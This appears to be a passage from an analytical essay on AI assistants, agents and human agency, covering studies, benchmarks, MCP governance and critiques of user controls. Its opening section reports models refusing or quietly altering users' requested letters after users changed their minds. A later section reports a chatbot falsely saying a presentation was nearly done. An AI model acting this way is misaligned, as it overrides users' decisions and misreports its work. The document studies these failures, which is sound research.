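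### Changing one's mind

A Dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The user doesn't have to explain everything again, but relying on those memories could cause problems if her goals change.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested this on six AI models. In one scenario, software played an executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive and the model discussed the decision for ten rounds. In two versions, the executive repeatedly affirmed that removing Alex was right, then asked for an email offering to reinstate him. In another, the executive came to regret the removal, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

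The models produced the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45, usually asking for an explanation first, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the preceding conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the resistance came from that conversation.

Some of this behavior is defensible, because the executive had reversed a firm position without giving a reason and a good human assistant might also have asked why. Changing the text without being asked, which happened in 71 of the 197 cases, is harder to defend, although most of these changes only softened the tone. In a second scenario, however, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of the 90 responses, only 9 carried out that decision, while 45 withheld the email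 and 36 instead announced a pause or delay in going public.

Yang then examined what people do with such a letter. In an experiment, 360 American adults managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup. They worked on a letter urging others to invest, with help from an assistant whose replies Yang had written in advance. The startup's main backer then withdrew most of its money. All the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

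When the assistant complied, 53 of 60 participants sent the cancellation. Another 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change. They could read the whole letter and ask for corrections, but 45 sent it unchanged, seven sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. This group lost much of its control over the outcome but felt no more pressure. On a seven-point scale, its members rated the assistant's attempts to change their minds at 2.37 on average, compared with 2.57 among those whose assistant complied.

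The figure 45 probably overstates the harm, because 34 of these people said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. Reading the letter may have persuaded some of them, but 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also came to prefer a suspension. The other 11 still wanted to cancel, although they had sent a letter that did something else. Nobody had real money at stake, and participants could not edit the letter themselves. Even so, the experiment gives reason for caution about relying on users' approval. A user can check the price of a meal quickly, but to check an email she has to compare its meaning with what she asked for.

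Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any material change outside the letter and get separate approval for it. But in another group, where the assistant asked permission before offering its opinion, only 61 per cent of participants sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when it complied at once. Yang would save such interruptions for high-stakes decisions.

These experiments used histories within one long conversation, so they do not show how memory built up over months would affect a Dot, which also runs on a newer model. Users have some ways to correct that memory. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows some of the memories and past chats behind an answer, and that people can delete or correct outdated memories. But OpenAI explains that the software also curates memories automatically in the background, and users have little reason to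 correct conclusions about themselves that they have never seen.

### Asking the assistant what to want

Direct evidence on whether assistants shape people's wishes comes mostly from conversations, not from agents that act through someone's accounts. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

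They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, a woman who wants to save a forest from development might ask an AI to draft her comment to the planners because she is too busy to write it. If she sends a draft that misstates her position, her action does not fit her values, even though her beliefs are accurate and her value judgements are her own.

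Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for handing over value judgements or personal decisions were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 such conversations.

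The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". An agent that books trains is probably more like the software conversations, while one that answers personal email could both write and send many of these messages.

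The ratings are imprecise. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Signs of actual harm were less common than potential harm. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

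Users were also more likely to give a thumbs-up to responses in conversations with more potential for disempowerment. People may simply like to defer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not always harmful. But a company that trained its assistant to earn approval could end up encouraging the conversations that users are most likely to regret.

### Testing assistants for agency

A company could instead test directly for behaviour that supports people's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is one such test. An AI model wrote thousands of imaginary user requests, and the researchers selected 500 for each of six behaviours, then gave all 3,000 to 25 models. Another AI model scored each response out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

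| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for essential information that is missing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major choice to the user | 39.2% |
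| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's partner | 33.0% |

These are averages for models from 2025 and earlier. Newer models were already improving at asking clarifying questions, with GPT-5 and three others scoring between 62 and 81 per cent. This matters for agents because one that guesses at a missing detail may buy the wrong ticket. But newer models did not improve on every measure. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent.

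The behaviours can also conflict. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and scored highest on leaving decisions to users (59.5 per cent), but they scored lowest on respecting unusual preferences (25.1 per cent). A model that often challenges users' choices will sometimes protect them from rash decisions, but it will also lecture them about some harmless ones.

The test for important decisions is the most debatable. Its imaginary users ask the model to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, explain why they want it to decide, and say they will act on the answer. The model loses points if it decides, because Sturgeon and colleagues assume that one brief exchange is too little to base such a choice on. That assumption is sensible for a decision about a job, but a person who knowingly hands over a choice is also exercising agency. Agreement among human raters was low, averaging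 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 between the AI judge and the raters' average score.

Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as a ranking. They also tested only single replies, so a high score would not show that an agent behaves well over weeks of access to someone's email.

### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often say it has made them more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and the research firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. They used diaries, interviews, and visits to people's homes and offices.

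Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their lives. Some gains were plainly real. Liam photographed a broken door, learned what the part was called and fixed the door. Koh, whose son is autistic, learned enough about support services to question the clinicians. Other gains are harder to verify. Rhonda, for example, estimated that AI had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80 per cent.

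Rhonda's case also shows that a failure may matter little to someone who feels this way. A chatbot promised to build her a presentation for investors, repeatedly said it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, because she valued what it had done for her overall, including helping her leave a religious cult. That may be a reasonable judgement, but for several hours she had felt that the presentation was being made when nobody was working on it.

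People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. They may have benefited most, since they had the fewest alternatives, but they would also have the most to lose if they were mistaken about those gains. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate boost may not lead to lasting ability or material improvement. They recruited only daily chatbot users, which excluded anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up in frustration.

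The difference between felt and actual control is easier to measure with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent leaves a record of its actions. Researchers could ask users what they had told their agents to do, compare the answers with what the agents did, and see whether the users who felt most in control actually were.

### The protocol that connects agents to services

Even an agent that follows instructions perfectly can do only what other services let it do. It can operate a website through a browser, as a person would, or use a connection made for software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the main standard for such connections. A calendar company, for instance, can run a server that lists tools for finding a free hour or adding an appointment. The agent reads the list, picks a tool and sends a request, and the server returns the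 result.

With a shared standard, developers don't have to build a separate connection between every agent and every service. Connecting ten agents to 1,000 services separately would take up to 10,000 connections. If they all use a common protocol, each agent and each service has to support it only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large companies adopted one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), within months of its release.

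In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Gamba and colleagues, a Governing Board controls strategic investments, the budget and membership criteria. Its platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a company's influence depends on how much it pays. User organisations have no formal seat, and a person harmed by a technical decision has no formal way to challenge it.

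Gamba and colleagues think this matters more than how well any company trains its agent. The protocol defines what counts as a tool, which data may flow and what authorisation an agent needs. If it had no way for a user to grant access to her bank records for a single day, every agent that relied on it would have to ask for more access than she wanted to give, however loyal its maker had tried to make it. The foundation was set up about a year after the protocol, before users had organised at all, whereas volunteers had years to build their ad-blocking lists before companies set up bodies to govern the field.

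Other standards bodies have made stronger commitments to users. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical standards, directs that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict. Gamba and colleagues want the foundation to give users' representatives formal standing and a way to contest decisions that harm users. They also suggest a duty to users like the one financial advisers owe their clients.

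### The case for letting industry govern

The companies on the board build the agents and run many of the services, so they know where connections fail and can fix security problems quickly. A slower process with more parties might leave users exposed for longer. Rivals on the same board also have a reason to stop one another from shaping the standard to their own advantage. Google faced no such check when it alone decided what Chrome's extensions could do.

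The foundation is also fairly open. The specification is public, and anyone may propose a change. Maintainers meet every two weeks and publish their notes. Anyone can run their own MCP software without a large company's permission, which is a safeguard for people with the skill to do so.

Gamba and colleagues reply that being able to comment on a proposal doesn't give people power over the outcome. They are right that rival companies can share interests that conflict with those of their users. For example, the companies might all prefer a standard that made it awkward to move an agent's memory to a competitor. But the board powers that Gamba and colleagues list concern money and membership, while technical changes go through the public proposal process. Their case rests on who holds these powers and what happened to older technologies, not on an MCP decision that went against users. It is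 a good reason to add safeguards early, but weak evidence that the board will abuse its position.

Besides the protocol, websites and the companies that host agents can also limit what agents do. Dots have their own browsers, so they can sometimes use a website that offers no MCP connection, but the website can block them. Most people use agents hosted by a company, and that company decides which MCP servers its agents may contact. Even a perfectly fair protocol would not help a user whose provider refused to connect her agent to a cheaper rival's shop.

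Regulators could deal with this, but the EU's AI Act does not mention "agentic systems", and Gamba and colleagues don't expect the relevant technical standards until 2027. Only the companies running the agents can now read records of what the agents do, and Gamba and colleagues want outsiders, including public bodies, to be able to read them too. One user who sees two dinner suggestions can't tell whether her agent favours certain restaurants, but a consumer group with records from 10,000 users could find out. González Pérez found the pattern in the Dutch tax office's decisions in a similar way, by comparing her clients' letters.

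## Objections to designing agency

Letting consumer groups read agents' records would be one more attempt to design agency, like a better feed button or a right of appeal. Some critics doubt the whole approach. Answering one of their objections can strengthen another. For example, rules that spare people work may also take choices away from them.

### Programmed freedom

Pop Stefanija wants to assemble agency partly by "programming" it into technology, which sounds like a contradiction.

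1. People exercise agency only when they act on their own reflection.
2. Designers who build reflection into a device decide when and how people reflect.
3. People who reflect on cue are following the designers' script.

*Conclusion: designed agency is not agency.*

One video app might stop for ten seconds before every video to ask the user whether she really wants to watch it, with no way to turn this off. Another might pause only if she sets it to, and let her choose when the pause comes and how long it lasts.

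The objection is right about the first app. After a week, the user probably looks out the window for ten seconds and taps "Yes". Even if she watches less, the designers chose that goal for her.

Suppose she uses the second app to set a one-minute pause after 11 pm because she wants more sleep. This pause is longer than the first app's, but it serves her own purpose. If she locked the setting until morning, she would have no more control at midnight than the first app's user, but she would still have chosen the restriction. The main problem with the first app is therefore that its user neither chose the pause nor can change it, rather than that she has to wait.

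A critic can answer that the second app has a script too, since its designers guessed that some people want pauses and decided which settings to offer. That is true, but the third premise treats any influence by a designer as if it dictated what people do. Rubel and colleagues' voter in a wheelchair needs a ramp to reach the ballot box. The ramp's builder makes a guess about voters but does not cast her vote. If people with different reasons end up doing different things, that is one sign that a designer has supplied the conditions for a choice rather than the choice itself. The ramp serves voters of every party, and the second app gives pauses only to people who want them, while the first app treats everyone alike.

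Defaults are harder to judge, because an app has to start with some setting. Uber's app for drivers lines up the next passenger before the current ride ends unless the driver changes this. Rubel and colleagues find the default acceptable as long as Uber does not covertly reset it, because drivers may have their own reasons for wanting it. But they object to a bonus scheme that gave higher rates to drivers who had completed enough rides the week before. One driver gave 94 rides in about three days to reach the top tier. He could have stopped at any time, but in their view the scheme was built to keep drivers working toward the next reward to the detriment of their health.

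The objection succeeds against pauses that users cannot remove, and it weakens the case for the interfaces Pop Stefanija wants, which would bind users to slower decisions. It does not apply to settings that people can use for their own ends. Designers may find this uncomfortable, because an app with mandatory pauses could well produce more reflection than one with optional settings, which most people might never open. A reasonable compromise would be to ask each new user once whether she wants a pause and accept her answer.

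### More control, more chores

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove criticised what he calls privacy self-management. Under this approach, the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. His criticism extends easily to other kinds of control:

1. Using a control takes time and knowledge.
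2. People deal with far more systems than they have the time or knowledge to manage.
3. When they fail to manage them, others blame them for it.

*Conclusion: more controls mean more work and more blame, with little more power.*

Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, compares relying on privacy rights such as deletion to giving one person a dagger to fight an army. If a woman wanted 600 companies to delete her data and each request took ten minutes, one round would take 100 hours. The companies would meanwhile keep collecting her data, so she would soon have to start again.

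Even with more time, people could not foresee every risk of sharing their data. A photograph used to reveal what was in the picture, but now it may also record where it was taken, and software can identify the people in it. Nobody could have weighed that risk twenty years ago. One person's decision also affects others, since people who share their genetic data also share some of their relatives' data.

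Solove complains that when people don't use their privacy rights, commentators treat this as proof that they don't care about privacy. *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (Solove and Hartzog, 2024) cites research by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen showing that people also blame themselves when companies use their data in unexpected ways. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove criticised California's privacy agency for suggesting that it was up to individuals to act.

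The same agency has since provided one of the best replies to him, by showing that a well-designed control can remove chores. In January 2026 it launched a platform that sends a single request to more than 600 data brokers, telling them to delete a person's data and stop selling it. Data brokers are companies that trade in personal data they did not get directly from the people concerned. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) reports that over 325,000 people had signed up by July. To contact 600 brokers separately, they would have had to send 195 million requests in total. Since August the brokers have also had to repeat the deletion every 45 days, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) explains.

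Still, 325,000 people are fewer than one in a hundred Californians, and brokers may keep selling the data of most of the others. This suggests an answer to a question that Pop Stefanija raises but leaves open: "How much agency is too much agency?" A control requires too much of people if those who never use it go without protection they need. DROP takes far less effort than sending 600 letters, but it still fails this test. A law that stopped brokers from selling data without permission would come closer to passing it.

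Solove prefers rules of that kind. He distinguishes individuals having control from data use being under control, and thinks the law should concentrate on the second. According to Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, Solove now wants the law to hold technology companies accountable much as it does food and drug companies, for example by making them liable for negligent design. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows what rules leave to individuals. Food inspectors keep unsafe products out of shops, but shoppers still choose what to eat. Similarly, someone whose feed met every safety standard might still want fewer betting videos.

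Solove and Hartzog are more pessimistic about what people do with control. They retell Kafka's parable of a man who waits until he dies for permission to pass through a gate, although the doorkeeper does nothing to stop him. They argue that people who receive control over their data "will give it right back". Some evidence supports this, including research in which people revealed more about themselves when they had more control over their information. But a parable cannot show how common such surrender is. Solove and Hartzog's own remedy also requires people to use their votes to restrain companies, which would be hard to expect if people gave back every power they received.

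Individual rights also help to enforce general rules because, as Solove points out, regulators learn of many violations from individual complaints. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* similarly argues for keeping privacy notices even if consent is mostly a fiction, since people should not lose even a flawed means of strengthening their agency. Solove considers self-management necessary and concedes that paternalistic rules deny people choices even more directly. His criticism still allows for individual control, though not as people's main protection.

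### When the software is right more often

Another objection is that people should not always have control, even when they can. The argument is that decisions should be right as often as possible, so if software makes fewer mistakes when nobody can overrule it, nobody should be able to. Solove and Hartzog doubt that adding a human improves automated decisions in many contexts, and some experiments with human reviewers are discouraging.

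The objection runs together two kinds of human control, which the following invented figures for 10,000 benefit claims separate.

| Procedure | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 300 |
| A reviewer corrects 60 errors but adds 140 | 380 |
| No reviewer, but appeals correct 150 errors and add 20 | 170 |

In this case, the agency should dismiss the reviewer and keep the appeals, because claimants can supply facts that the software lacks. With different figures, appeals could add more errors than they corrected.

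Even if they did, claimants might still be entitled to a say, because a say has some value apart from its results. Rubel and colleagues distinguish wrongs from harms, and we can show the difference by extending their example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. Suppose her husband votes for her and, being better informed, picks the candidate who will serve her interests best. He has still wronged her, even though she gets a better result than she would have got by herself.

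But a patient is not wronged in this way when software reads her scan without asking what she thinks a shadow on it is. Whether the shadow is a tumour is a factual question, and she has no special knowledge of the answer. She should have a say in whether to have the scan and what treatment to accept, because those decisions depend on what she wants from her life.

Many public decisions involve questions of both fact and value. Software might become extremely good at establishing whether a Child Benefit claimant has moved abroad, but whether to stop her money before anyone has checked depends on who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Greater accuracy would make that question less pressing by reducing mistakes, but it would not resolve it.

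How much accuracy is worth giving up depends largely on who the errors harm. A viewer who ignores an excellent recommendation loses only some of his own time, whereas a driver who overrides a sound emergency brake may kill somebody else. Rubel and colleagues regard a loss of freedom as bad in itself but accept that other values, such as public health, can outweigh it. The objection therefore defeats the idea that a person must be able to overrule every automated decision, but people can still have a claim to contest the result and to help decide what the software is for.

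### Complying on paper

Companies build most of the user controls that the law requires, and some of those companies make money by steering users. No law can specify every detail of an interface, so a pessimist would conclude that such companies will satisfy the letter of any requirement and keep steering users.

Formal consent can mean very little. Rubel and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Europol, the EU's police agency, offered free Wi-Fi to anyone who accepted its terms. One clause assigned the user's first-born child to the provider "for the duration of eternity", and six people agreed. Brainly, a site where students help one another with homework, reserved the right to change its terms at any time without notice, so even a user who read every word could not know what terms would bind her a month later.

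User controls can even help the business they appear to restrain. In *Managed Sovereigns* (2023), Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that privacy self-management governs the flows of personal data that help platforms dominate advertising. Once a user has clicked "Accept", the company can justify using her data by citing her permission.

A better target does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2012 YouTube stopped optimising its recommendations for clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles, and gave more weight to viewing time. It expected viewers to be more satisfied and see more advertisements. Viewing time then grew by half each year until 2015, but Rubel and colleagues argue that the change also favoured conspiracy theorists, whose videos hold people's attention. They suggest that a business model based on engagement may itself have to be abandoned.

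Enforcement changes which designs are profitable for a company. Suppose an awkward menu earns a company €50 million a year, and each year there is a one in ten chance of a €200 million fine for it. The expected fine is €20 million a year, so keeping the menu is profitable. If the chance rose to three in ten, the expected fine would be €60 million, and a company that cared only about money would fix the menu. In *Enforcing Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) finds that government penalties are usually too mild and too rare to deter companies, and argues that private lawsuits should supplement them. Meta complied slowly in the Netherlands, under a daily penalty and with Bits of Freedom checking its apps, which suggests that pressure from several sides can work.

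Critics of individual control cannot use the incentive objection as a reason to prefer general duties, because companies can reduce those to formalities too. Solove and Hartzog concede that the GDPR requires companies to assess privacy risks but is vague enough to let them do so perfunctorily.

The objection is strongest where nobody can measure success. A regulator can test whether pressing "Not Interested" reduces the number of betting videos, and can vary the test so that engineers cannot prepare for it. Testing whether an app "encourages reflection" is harder, and a company could meet that requirement with a pop-up that everyone dismisses. Lawmakers should therefore require effects that outsiders can check, even though these cover only part of what makes agency meaningful.

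### Refusing a system

A control that works perfectly may still be the wrong remedy. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing, argues in *Resisting AI* (2022) that AI damages society "in ways that can't be fixed". His case against making such systems controllable can be put as follows:

1. Some systems do harm because of what they are for, and no user could correct this.
2. Controls make these systems look acceptable and so help to keep them in use.

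*Conclusion: people should refuse or abolish them.*

*Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) describes NarxCare, software that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. According to the paper, NarxCare has counted drugs prescribed for sick dogs, because vets write these prescriptions in the owner's name. As a result, doctors have denied painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. Past sexual abuse has also served as a predictor of addiction.

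A correction form would deal with the dog's prescription, but it would not help a woman whose score was high because somebody had abused her. That record is accurate, and she objects to anyone using it against her. Her doctor may be unable to help, because many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult such databases or face professional sanctions.

McQuillan calls AI governance "timid" because it accepts from the start what people are already subjected to. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to make a system controllable before asking whether anyone should run it.

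McQuillan's general claim is much weaker. In their review of *Resisting AI*, Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) find that the book lacks the detailed technical analysis needed to support its claims about AI's effects on society. The NarxCare case shows that one predictor should be removed, and perhaps the whole score. To justify abolishing the score, McQuillan would also have to compare it with what would replace it. Doctors would still have to decide whom to trust with opioids, and their hunches might be just as unfair and harder to inspect.

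The second premise also needs evidence. A right of appeal can make a bad system look respectable, but it can also produce the cases that end the system, as legal challenges ended Robodebt.

McQuillan does not reject all computing. He wants workers' councils and people's assemblies to turn existing technology into a "machinery of the commons". This would also be an attempt to build agency through institutions, but companies and governments would not set the agenda. He told Transforming Society that when he began his book, people were writing about making AI fairer but not opposing the technology itself, and that ideas of refusal and abolition had since spread widely.

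Refusal can be an exercise of agency, since someone who declines a service after thinking about it is acting on her own judgment. Institutions can protect her by making refusal easy, as California's deletion platform does, and by ensuring that she does not suffer for it. A patient who refused a risk score would need a doctor who was free to judge her case without one. If only a few people refused, the law would also have to stop pharmacists from treating refusal as a sign of addiction.

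Some systems cannot work if individuals may opt out. A fraud check that people could decline would miss most fraudsters. People then have to refuse together, through a legislature, a court or a body such as a German works council. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, and Belgium has banned loot boxes, randomised rewards that players buy in video games. Bans protect people who would never get round to refusing, but they also overrule players who enjoy the gamble.

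Whoever decides for the group needs the power to reject a system before anyone designs its controls. Suppose an elected panel of benefit claimants could choose only how many days' warning people get before a data match leads to the suspension of their benefits. The panel would have some influence over the data match, but it could not refuse it.
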